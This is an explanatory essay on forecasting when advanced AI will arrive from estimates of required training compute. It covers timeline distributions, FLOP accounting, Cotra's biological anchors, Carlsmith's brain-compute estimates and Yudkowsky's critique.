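# Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive when the computing power it needs is unknown

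## What a timeline distribution is and how computing power enters it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing software without human help or doing nearly any job that a person can do at a computer. Many of these forecasts are based on computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation it will take to produce the AI system and how quickly the available computation is growing, then predicts that the system will arrive in the year when enough is available. The roboticist Hans Moravec was already reasoning this way in the 1970s, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" turned the method into a long quantitative model. The method's weak point is that estimates of the computation required differ by more than a factor of ten billion, too wide a range for a single middle value to represent. The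 forecast therefore has to be a probability distribution, and the forecaster has to justify its shape.

### Reading a distribution over dates

A timeline distribution spreads 100 percent of probability over the possible arrival dates for advanced AI, and may reserve some for "never". Forecasters draw it as a density curve or a cumulative curve. A density curve shows how concentrated the probability is around each date, and the area under it between 2030 and 2035 is the chance that advanced AI arrives in those years. The height of a cumulative curve at 2035 is the chance that it arrives by then.

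The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50 percent. The peak, or mode, is the date at which the density is highest. An 80 percent interval runs from the date with 10 percent of the probability before it to the date with 10 percent after it, leaving a 20 percent chance that the event falls outside.

These numbers can sit surprisingly far apart. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, the worked example is a distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027. The event is the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's density peaks in 2028, yet only 27 percent of the probability lies that early. The median is 2030, and the 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The curve climbs steeply for a couple of years and then tails off over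 decades, so 2028 is the likeliest single year and the event will still probably come later. Cut into US presidential terms, the same curve gives 28 percent to the current term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after and 24 percent to everything beyond. (Whether one date should ever stand in for such a curve is a question for later.)

Kokotajlo's view has since changed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote, gives the same event a 35 to 65 percent chance of happening before 2028.

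### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Forecasters measure the speed of a computer or brain in FLOP per second. They use FLOP for the total computation in a training run, the long process of adjustment through which an AI system acquires its skills. A machine that performs 10^13 FLOP per second performs about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in a year. Older writers count "operations" or "calculations" per second instead, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in these forecasts.

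Forecasters compare such numbers by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six is a factor of a million. Forecasters usually plot the numbers on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same width.

Training compute is the total that goes into producing a system, and running compute is what the finished system uses as it works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a rule of thumb that links them for ordinary neural networks. Running the network once on one piece of input takes about two FLOP per connection. Learning from that piece takes three times as much, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to adjust it, and the backward pass costs twice the forward one. For a network with N connections that sees D training examples once each:

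training compute ≈ 3 × 2N × D = 6ND

Training a language model with a hundred billion connections on ten trillion examples, each a word or part of a word, takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Running it takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each word or part of a word it produces. Somebody who knows only how much computation running the model takes can't calculate how much training takes, because that also depends on the number of training examples, D, which can be almost anything.

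Effective compute is the usual way to put improvements in hardware and algorithms on one scale. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* starts from "physical FLOP", the computation that a given year's spending can buy at that year's chip prices, and adjusts it for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP". If algorithms now need a tenth of the computation they needed in the base year to reach the same performance, a run of 10^26 physical FLOP counts as 10^27 effective FLOP.

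The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, pointed out in August 2026 that nobody can measure effective compute without first choosing a measure of capability to define "the same performance", since an algorithm might be ten times more efficient at one thing and twice as efficient at another. The group also called the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", and its website now shows a composite benchmark score by default instead. These forecasts still commonly use effective compute, but it is less precise than the exponents make it look.

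### The crossing rule

The compute requirement, R, is the effective compute needed to train the system. The growth path, E(t), is the effective compute of the largest training run at time t. Under the crossing rule, the system arrives in the first year in which E(t) is at least R.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a plain-language summary of Cotra's report, states the rule in terms of money, with advanced AI arriving when AI laboratories can afford to train a human-brain-sized model on the hardest tasks people do. If the required compute, R, were known, the rule would give one date. When R is uncertain, the chance of arrival by a given year is the chance that R is no larger than the effective compute available that year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that R is 10^28 FLOP or less, and expects training runs to reach that size in 2029. The forecast then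 gives a 30 percent chance of arrival by 2029.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) describes the hardware required to build a mind as falling each year as knowledge improves, while the hardware available rises, until at some point the two meet. This is the same inequality, with the requirement divided by algorithmic progress instead of the supply multiplied by it. Yudkowsky uses it to object to such forecasts. The date depends on the supply of computing power, the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and a function that turns any given level of knowledge into a hardware requirement. People can plot only the first of these, and Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction. That seems right about any single date. A broad distribution at least reflects the ignorance, but it can still be centered in the wrong place, and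 Yudkowsky is scathing about forecasters who widen their error bars around a median that came from a bad argument.

The rule also assumes that only computation is in short supply. Karnofsky says a developer also needs researchers, experiments and, perhaps most important, a way to let the system attempt the task a huge number of times and learn by trial and error. That may be prohibitively hard to set up for a task like running a research project over many months. Data may be a constraint too. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, personally forecasts a later date partly because data might fall behind.

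New ideas can move the date either way. Effective compute includes a multiplier for ideas that let existing methods use less computing power, but it cannot account for an idea without which the task is impossible at any scale. Karnofsky, however, finds it hard to rule out that ingenuity will produce a method that needs far less computing power than brute-force training, in which case a requirement based on brute force is too high.

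A company or government may also deliberately delay training a system that it could afford. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for this. Its supporting documents implied an adjustment for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Its forecasts are now explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their November forecast, although the same post urges the industry to pause. Anyone who wants the actual probability of arrival by a given date has to account separately for the chance of a pause.

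### Two early point estimates

Moravec's argument in the 1988 book *Mind Children* is the simplest version of the crossing rule. Moravec started with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose circuitry scientists understood best. Robot vision programs did roughly what the retina does when it detects edges and motion, so Moravec could estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match it. Moravec's estimate, explained in *The Universal Robot*, was a billion computations per second. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion, or 10^13. In Yudkowsky's retelling, the book then extends the historical trend in computer speed, finds that supercomputers will reach that speed around 2010, and concludes that strong AI, meaning AI with general intelligence like a person's, will arrive around then.

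The hardware forecast was fairly accurate and, if anything, too slow. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) reports that several machines had passed 10^13 by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech had just reached that speed for about six million dollars by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008, which is too late by Moravec's account. But strong AI had not arrived by the end of 2010.

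Moravec gave a different account of the prediction in 2004. He wrote that the same 1988 calculation led to a $10,000 computer with the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030, and he did not count the supercomputers of the early 2000s because robotics researchers could not use them. The machines those researchers did use had stayed near a million operations per second for decades. So the same requirement and hardware trend can yield 2010 or 2030, depending on how much money the forecaster thinks will be spent on the machine. This is a good reason to define the growth path by the largest training run anyone carries out rather than by the largest computer in existence.

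Estimates of the requirement also changed, and even those of one careful person, Moravec, rose by a factor of 100. In 1974 he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10^12 per second. The retina argument raised this to 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up from retina to brain by volume instead of by number of neurons, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14.

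In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the human brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so around 2023. He called such hardware necessary but not sufficient, and argued that errors of orders of magnitude in the estimate would shift the dates by relatively few years.

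That last argument is strong, but it has limits. If computing power grows by g orders of magnitude a year, an error of k orders in the requirement moves the date by k/g years. Kurzweil estimated that computing power was doubling every year around 2000, which makes g about 0.3. At that rate, the gap between Moravec's 10^13 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16, a factor of 2,000 or 3.3 orders, moves the date by 11 years. An error of ten orders would move it by 33 years. Faster growth reduces these errors and slower growth increases them, but they never disappear. Both estimates are also speeds for running a brain and leave out the computation needed to train one, which is the subject of much of the later disagreement.

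The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) judges these early forecasters more favorably. It credits their method with "a surprisingly good track record" compared with what their contemporaries would probably have predicted, and notes that in about 2000 Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each gave a date in the late 2020s. Those dates look good at the end of 2026. It is less clear that they support the calculation behind them, since a requirement that omits training could produce the right year only with some luck. A date based on a point estimate of the requirement looks more precise than it is because the forecaster has left out the error in that estimate.

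### Fixing the event first

A forecaster has to define the milestone before estimating how much computing power it requires. The definition can shift the forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone.

"Transformative AI" is the loosest of the common choices. Karnofsky defines it as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", and narrows this to systems that can automate essentially all the human activities behind scientific and technological advance. Ord means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. These definitions capture what people care about, but a change in the world depends on adoption, law and investment as well as on the system's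 capabilities, and the crossing rule covers only capabilities.

A second choice is AI able to replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs, the wording that Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil all used for forecasts in 2023. "Able to" means the milestone depends on capability, so employers who are slow to adopt AI do not delay it. "Current" fixes the list of jobs, which would otherwise change as AI took some of them over. The threshold is 99 percent because full automation of remote work, for which Ord reports Erdil's median as 2045, would require AI to do even the job that is hardest to automate.

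The AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" is a much narrower milestone than a system that can do nearly every remote job. It is reached when the leading AI company, if forced to give up either its human programmers or its AI coding tools, would give up the programmers. No company is likely to face that choice, but outsiders can get a rough idea of the answer by estimating how much AI speeds up the company's programmers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a factor of two at that time and a factor of 20 at the milestone. A system could pass this test while being mediocre at law or biology, so it should need less compute than the broader system and arrive earlier.

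Forecasters who give different dates may therefore be forecasting different events. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, while Kokotajlo gave a median of 2030 for top-expert AI. That gap reflects both different opinions about AI and different events, and the two effects can't be separated using the two medians alone.

Even a carefully worded definition of advanced AI leaves some vagueness about when it has arrived. Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a cloud covering the top of a mountain. The idea of being inside the cloud is useful to hikers on the ground, who bring ropes because they expect poor visibility. As they climb, visibility falls so gradually that nobody can name the moment they entered the cloud, though once above it they all agree that they were inside at some point. Ord thinks the gradual transition to AGI has already begun. In February 2026 an article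 in *Nature* argued that existing AI systems should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the matter is open to debate.

For a compute forecast, this means that even a perfect model would return a range. If reasonable judges would disagree by an order of magnitude about how much compute the same threshold requires, the distribution should include that disagreement along with the other sources of uncertainty. This added uncertainty is small relative to a forecast that spans 30 years, but a good deal larger relative to one like that of Lifland and colleagues, who expect an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary at some point in 2027.

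Once the event is fixed, the forecaster's remaining steps are these:

1. Estimate the compute requirement from brains and evolution, and again from existing AI systems.
2. Spread probability around each estimate across orders of magnitude.
3. Combine the results into one compute distribution, keeping some weight for the case that every estimate is wrong.
4. Convert that distribution into dates by way of the growth path.
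5. Decide whether there is good reason for the result to have two peaks.
6. Check it against what has already happened, and revise it.
7. Choose what to report.

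## Estimating required compute from the brain and from evolution

The human brain is proof that general intelligence is physically possible, so forecasters have long used it to guess how much computation such intelligence takes. They can add up the computation one brain performs as a person grows up, or the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to that brain. Either total can serve as an anchor, or starting guess. Both depend on how much a nervous system computes per second.

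### The brain's speed

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. How many FLOP the brain "really" performs is a different question, and it may have no single answer.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on a count of signals. Neurons communicate by sending brief electrical spikes across synapses, the junctions between one neuron and the next. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a spike somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. The simplest model spends one FLOP on each, to add the spike's effect to the receiving neuron's voltage. A budget of 100 FLOP leaves room for learning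 and for more complicated chemistry:

low end: 10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP per second

high end: 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP per second

The computer also has to work out when each of the 10^11 neurons fires. This takes between 100 and a million FLOP per second for each neuron, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, the same range as before. Carlsmith says he chose the ends of the range rather than deriving them.

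Other assumptions give higher estimates. A simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, needs at least 10^17 FLOP per second. One research group needed a large artificial network to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and simulating the whole brain that way would take 10^21 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates more convincing, and the best of them is a test of the method on a machine people understand. Nvidia's V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It actually performs 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's compute in the same way if much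 of the brain's machinery is there to cope with noise, or if large groups of neurons all represent the same thing.

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up the compute they use to the whole brain. The classic example is Moravec's retina estimate, and Carlsmith's version of it gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP per second. More recent networks that predict the retina's actual output signals need far more compute, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20. Comparing image-recognition programs with the visual cortex gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, using inputs that Carlsmith calls "very made-up".

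Physics also sets a limit through Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This caps the FLOP per second required only if each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP is enough to replace it. Carlsmith compares this to using the amount of mortar in an old bridge to limit how many bricks a replacement needs, which is little help if the old bridge was steel. Carlsmith accepts the cap anyway, largely because neurons waste so much energy. A single cortical spike uses more than a billion times the minimum for erasing one bit.

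The remaining method compares how fast brains and computers move data. By one rough estimate, the V100 moves data faster than the brain, which suggests that the brain computes no faster than the chip's 10^14 FLOP per second. Another version gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith did not check these figures closely and gives them little weight.

Overall, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. These estimates deserve some suspicion because Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, the experts may have leaned towards low numbers, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one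 across a wide range of situations.

### One lifetime

A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to get from birth to peak productivity. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied that by the brain's speed to get the lifetime anchor ("TAI" is transformative AI):

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A human lifetime's worth of computation is a small amount. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2019. By 2022, according to Epoch AI, Google had used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM. PaLM did not transform the world, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of that time.

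Cotra never expected a human lifetime's computation to be enough to train advanced AI, and raised the median by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27. One reason is that AI systems learn slowly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Another reason is that babies may inherit expectations about faces, solid objects and the structure of language, which an AI system would have to learn or its programmers would have to supply. Cotra describes the choice of three orders of magnitude as somewhat arbitrary. She then assigned less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, which raised the median to 10^28.

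Even 10^28 seemed too low to Cotra, because the distribution around it implied a good chance that a company could have trained a transformative model in 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies had that much money, but none had trained such a model.

### All of evolution

The lifetime anchor leaves out the evolution that produced the newborn's brain. The evolution anchor counts the computation done over that whole process, assuming that AI researchers will search for intelligence about as efficiently as natural selection did. To estimate it, Cotra needed to know how long ago the first neurons appeared and how much computation nervous systems were doing at a typical moment since then.

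Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. For the typical moment, Cotra used nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and Cotra guessed that each one's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP per second:

10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^25 FLOP per second

10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

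The estimate uses worms because, averaged over evolutionary time, they account for far more computation than humans. Animals with tiny nervous systems have probably been about this common throughout, while there have been billions of humans for only a tiny fraction of that time. Today, seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP per second come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes.

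Cotra calculated and used 10^41 for this anchor, and Epoch AI's summary gives the same figure, but some secondary accounts give 10^45. That number does not follow from Cotra's inputs. It would require 10,000 times as many worms, or 10,000 times as much computation per worm neuron. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* uses 10^43 for a similar calculation that somebody posted online in about 2006, though Yudkowsky admits in a note to having forgotten the exact exponent. A forecaster could defend a total above 10^41 by also counting the forerunners of true neurons or the DNA of the simplest animals, both of which Cotra mentions. Simulating that DNA might take more computation than simulating the animals' nervous systems.

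Cotra left the median there even though engineers should be able to beat natural selection, for example by using smaller populations or a less noisy measure of success. That would lower the estimate, while the possible undercount would raise it. Cotra lets the two cancel, and calls this an "easy fudge". Still, the distribution leans towards lower values.

### The genome

The genome anchor accounts for the shortcut evolution took by searching through genomes instead of directly through all possible brains. A genome is a short set of instructions for growing something much larger. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each worth two bits, which comes to 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra uses this number as the number of parameters in the AI system, treating each byte of genome as one parameter. Parameters are the values that training adjusts, such as the strengths of a network's connections.

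To get from parameters to training compute, Cotra also needed a running speed and a length for each training example. The speed is 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times the brain's. The length comes from the assumption that the system has to acquire an ability that evolution selected for, such as learning new skills quickly, and that evolution got its feedback about once a generation. Each example therefore lasts between one year and 32 years of the system's experience, or about five years (1.6 × 10^8 seconds) on average. With one example per parameter:

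10^16 × (1.6 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^8) ≈ 10^33 FLOP

Cotra's own median is 3 × 10^33, because she estimates the number of examples from trends in existing AI systems rather than from a one-to-one rule.

Such a system would need to perform millions of operations with each parameter every time it runs, whereas an ordinary network performs between one and 100. Cotra doubted that researchers in 2020 could design it, since anyone who knew how would already have been saving a great deal of money on training. A more modest reading is that an ordinary, much larger network learns most things from short examples, and the genome's size indicates only how many very long examples it needs. Cotra found this more believable but still had doubts, because the mouse genome is about as long as the human one. If genome size determined the cost, training a model that runs at 10^11 FLOP per second, perhaps big enough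 to pick up new video games the way people do, should have cost about $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn that quickly, but had not succeeded by 2020.

### How much worse than nature

The running speed of 10^16 and the increase from 10^24 to 10^27 both adjust for inefficiency. People usually build things that perform worse than their natural counterparts, at least at first, so an AI system will probably need more computation than a brain to do the same work.

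Cotra based the size of the penalty partly on a brief survey by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised on the project. Christiano compared human technologies with natural equivalents and found that ours typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra treated the brain's speed as similar to a running cost and lifetime learning as similar to a manufacturing cost, so she gave the lifetime anchor the bigger penalty. Another reason for the difference is that a model that does more computation per second usually has more parameters, which need more training data, so a tenfold increase in speed raises training compute about a hundredfold.

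In early 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Thread 422*, highlighted a weakness in this reasoning that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had spotted. Schneider-Joseph described the penalty as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one, and traced it to comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the V100's energy efficiency with the brain's. The penalty is supposed to describe the AI algorithms of 2020, but the comparisons with kidneys and leaves have nothing to do with algorithms and would have produced nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

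The 2.5 orders of magnitude are more than the single order that Cotra applied to running speed, but the objection does not depend on the size of the penalty. Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, starting from 2020. If an analyst had made the same comparisons in 2000, reached the same requirement, and applied the same rate of progress, the requirement would have halved eight times by 2020, at one halving every two and a half years, and been about 250 times smaller than Cotra's. An analyst who started from 2040 would get a requirement about 250 times larger than Cotra's, and biological comparisons, such as the one with a kidney, do not show which starting year is right.

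Some of the evidence does reflect the algorithms of 2020, including GPT-3's hundred lifetimes of reading and the trends Cotra used to estimate how much training data a model needs. The criticism therefore most weakens the adjusted running speed, which is used in both the genome anchor and the neural network anchors, Cotra's estimates for training an ordinary network of about the brain's size.

### The objection to comparing resources

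Yudkowsky thinks that no adjustment can make these estimates reliable. His essay is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, then with the person who added up evolution's computation, and finally with Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra wrote the report. Each later opponent claims to have fixed the previous one's mistake by choosing a better biological quantity. Yudkowsky replies that they all make the same mistake, because brains, evolution and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in predicting how much another will need.

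Applied to energy, Moravec's reasoning would predict that advanced AI will arrive when engineers can deliver 20 watts to a computer, because that is roughly the power a brain uses. This sounds silly because people know something about how the two systems use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. People know much less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first advanced AI will use it. Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance only hides the mismatch, and that anyone who learned the details would find comparing computation as useless as comparing watts.

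Yudkowsky also gives reasons to think that a well-designed mind could need less computation than a brain. Most neurons fire at most 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second takes no more than about a hundred sequential steps, and the brain compensates by using billions of neurons in parallel. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but many slow processors cannot in general imitate a fast one. Some tasks that require an enormous amount of computation from neurons may therefore require little from a chip. Precise components can also imitate noisy ones more easily than the reverse.

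Yudkowsky expects the computing power required for advanced AI to fall, sometimes suddenly, as people learn more about how to build it. In 2007 the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings averaged the outputs of 107 separate models. Training a single bigger model would not have helped much, because nobody yet had a standard way of turning extra computation into better results. Deep learning provided one within a few years. A steady halving of the required computing power every two to three years does not describe that kind of change very well. Yudkowsky points out that it would imply that programmers limited to the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power as DeepMind's AlphaGo.

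Yudkowsky gave "mixture of experts", a way of building a large network out of smaller pieces, as an example of what might come next, but added that it would probably go nowhere. He was wrong about the technique, which has since become common in the largest language models, but his error somewhat supports the argument.

The comparison with 20 watts is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests, because engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts from the start, so energy on that scale never held AI back. A shortage of computing power plausibly did. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of the algorithms behind deep learning decades before they had enough computing power to make them competitive. Comparing the resources used by brains and AI can be informative if the resource is the one in short supply. But forecasters also need a reason to think that AI uses it about as well as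 a brain does, to within a few orders of magnitude, and a survey of kidneys and solar panels is weak evidence for that.

Yudkowsky makes one concession to people who insist on estimating the required compute from biology. He suggests they treat the compute used by evolution and the compute used by a single brain as two bad anchors, and expect the best estimate to move from the first towards the second over time. In 1960, researchers knew so little about minds that, given unlimited computing power, their quickest route to AI might have been to rerun evolution on computer programs. Researchers later developed gradient descent, which improves a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky reckons that this moved the estimate about ten orders of magnitude towards the single brain, and that later discoveries should move it further.

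An estimate based on today's methods is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Yudkowsky suggests that allowing for this would repeat mostly the same errors but give a slightly better answer. He would rather imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. The advice is sensible, but it implies only that the required compute will fall, not how fast, so nobody can derive a date from it.

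### Does a bound need brain-sized models to work?

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that the anchors are better for bounding the arrival date of advanced AI than for pinpointing it, since people will probably find something cheaper than brute-force training. Epoch AI's summary accordingly describes the date by which training one gigantic network becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI. On this view, the bound still holds even though the first advanced AI will use computation differently from a brain, as long as the difference makes it cheaper.

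Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in the dialogue. An upper bound on the requirement is a claim that some amount of computation is enough, and it fails if the brute-force method would not work with any amount. In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and guessed that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at around the level of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. The imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that if the method works, the computation it needs is an upper bound, and if it doesn't, Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling the estimate predictably too high. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this and separates two claims, that the biological estimates provide very little information about timing and that Open Philanthropy's dates are too late for other reasons.

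So a bound does need the assumption, but it does not need certainty. For the compute requirement R and any amount of computation x,

chance that R ≤ x is at least (chance that the method works) × (chance that it costs no more than x, if it works)

Methods that need less compute than brute force can only raise the probability that a given amount is enough. Suppose a forecaster gives brute force a 60 percent chance of working and, if it works, a 50 percent chance of needing less than 10^35 FLOP. The argument then guarantees only a 30 percent chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough. To guarantee 50 percent, the forecaster needs an amount that would be enough in 83 percent of the cases where brute force works, which could be several orders of magnitude higher. The argument gives almost no bound for someone as pessimistic about brute force as Yudkowsky was in 2021.

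That pessimism looks less reasonable now, because the best models have gone far beyond GPT-4. Developers got there by scaling up the recipe Yudkowsky had in mind and adding new kinds of training, including a great deal of trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is good evidence that large networks can go much further than Yudkowsky guessed. It is weaker evidence about what the methods of 2020, whose compute requirements Cotra estimated, would have achieved at the size of a brain.

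The evolution anchor gives a bound that doesn't depend on today's networks. It requires only that natural selection would produce intelligence again if rerun, and it has done so once. But people could only find themselves on a planet where it had worked, however unlikely that was. The estimate of 10^41 FLOP also counts only the computation done by nervous systems, not what it would take to simulate the world they lived in. Cotra expects that simulating an AI system's surroundings will generally take much less compute than running the system itself. That is reasonable for a body of text or an old video game, but harder to believe for a world rich enough to keep favoring cleverer animals for 600 million years. If simulating that world takes more compute than running the nervous systems, 10^41 FLOP would not be enough to repeat what evolution did.

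None of the anchors sets a lower bound on the compute required. Even the lowest, the lifetime figure, estimates the computation used by one way of learning, in a brain that evolution had already designed, and better software could need less. The evidence against very low requirements comes from training runs such as PaLM's, which used that much computation without producing advanced AI.

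## Estimating required compute from existing AI systems

Forecasters can use past training runs to rule out amounts of compute that have already proved too small. They can also measure how a network improves as it grows and trains on more data, then extrapolate that pattern to systems nobody has built. They disagree about how far to extrapolate: to a network the size of a brain, to writing an expert can't tell from a person's, to the ability to do a given share of paid work, or to the ability to complete tasks of a given length.

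### A network the size of a brain

The three neural network anchors, which drive most of Cotra's forecast, take only the size of the model from biology. The rest comes from machine learning. Her formula is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's running speed in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount of information is three or four words. P is the number of parameters, K × P^α is the number of training examples, and H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each example.

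Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times the brain's speed. To estimate the number of parameters, she assumed that each one performs between 1 and 100 FLOP every time the network runs, as in ordinary networks. She also assumed that a model working at human pace runs between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Human speech, reading and reaction times all suggest rates in that range. Each parameter would therefore perform between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per subjective second. Cotra chose about 30, and dividing F by this gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

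She estimated the number of examples partly from theory and partly from how much data existing systems need. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the values in one of her worked examples:

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 examples

training compute ≈ 10^16 × 6.5 × 10^14 × H = 6.5 × 10^30 × H

That leaves H. Cotra defines it as the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. With next-word prediction, the answer comes after every word. With a model that runs a business, it might take years. She split the plausible range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale:

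| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Formula with middle values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 FLOP | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 FLOP | 10^38 FLOP |

Cotra drew every input from a distribution instead of multiplying single values, which is probably why her medians are lower, by a factor of 20 in the short case and 2 in the long one. (Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32 for the short case and 10^37 for the long.)

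She also applied the formula to the smaller model that learns new video games, which would have cost only $2.25 million to train if genome size determined the cost. She guessed that it would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second, and assumed a horizon of one hour. Training would then take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it by 2020. That is consistent with the formula, but also with any other formula that makes the model expensive to train.

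### How long one example has to be

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon, which also underlies the genome anchor, is that a transformative model needs people's ability to learn quickly, which evolution developed with feedback about once a generation. Gradient descent had not become much more efficient over decades of use, so training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. An artificial version of evolution might have copies of a model compete and cooperate in a simulated world for several subjective years before anyone scored them. The simulation would have to run thousands of times faster than real time, or training would take too long.

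But developers may be able to avoid such long examples. Human overseers can reward behavior that usually leads to good results later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills can also carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. The long-term part of a job may also be simple to learn. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played 20-minute games well with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy hardly mattered.

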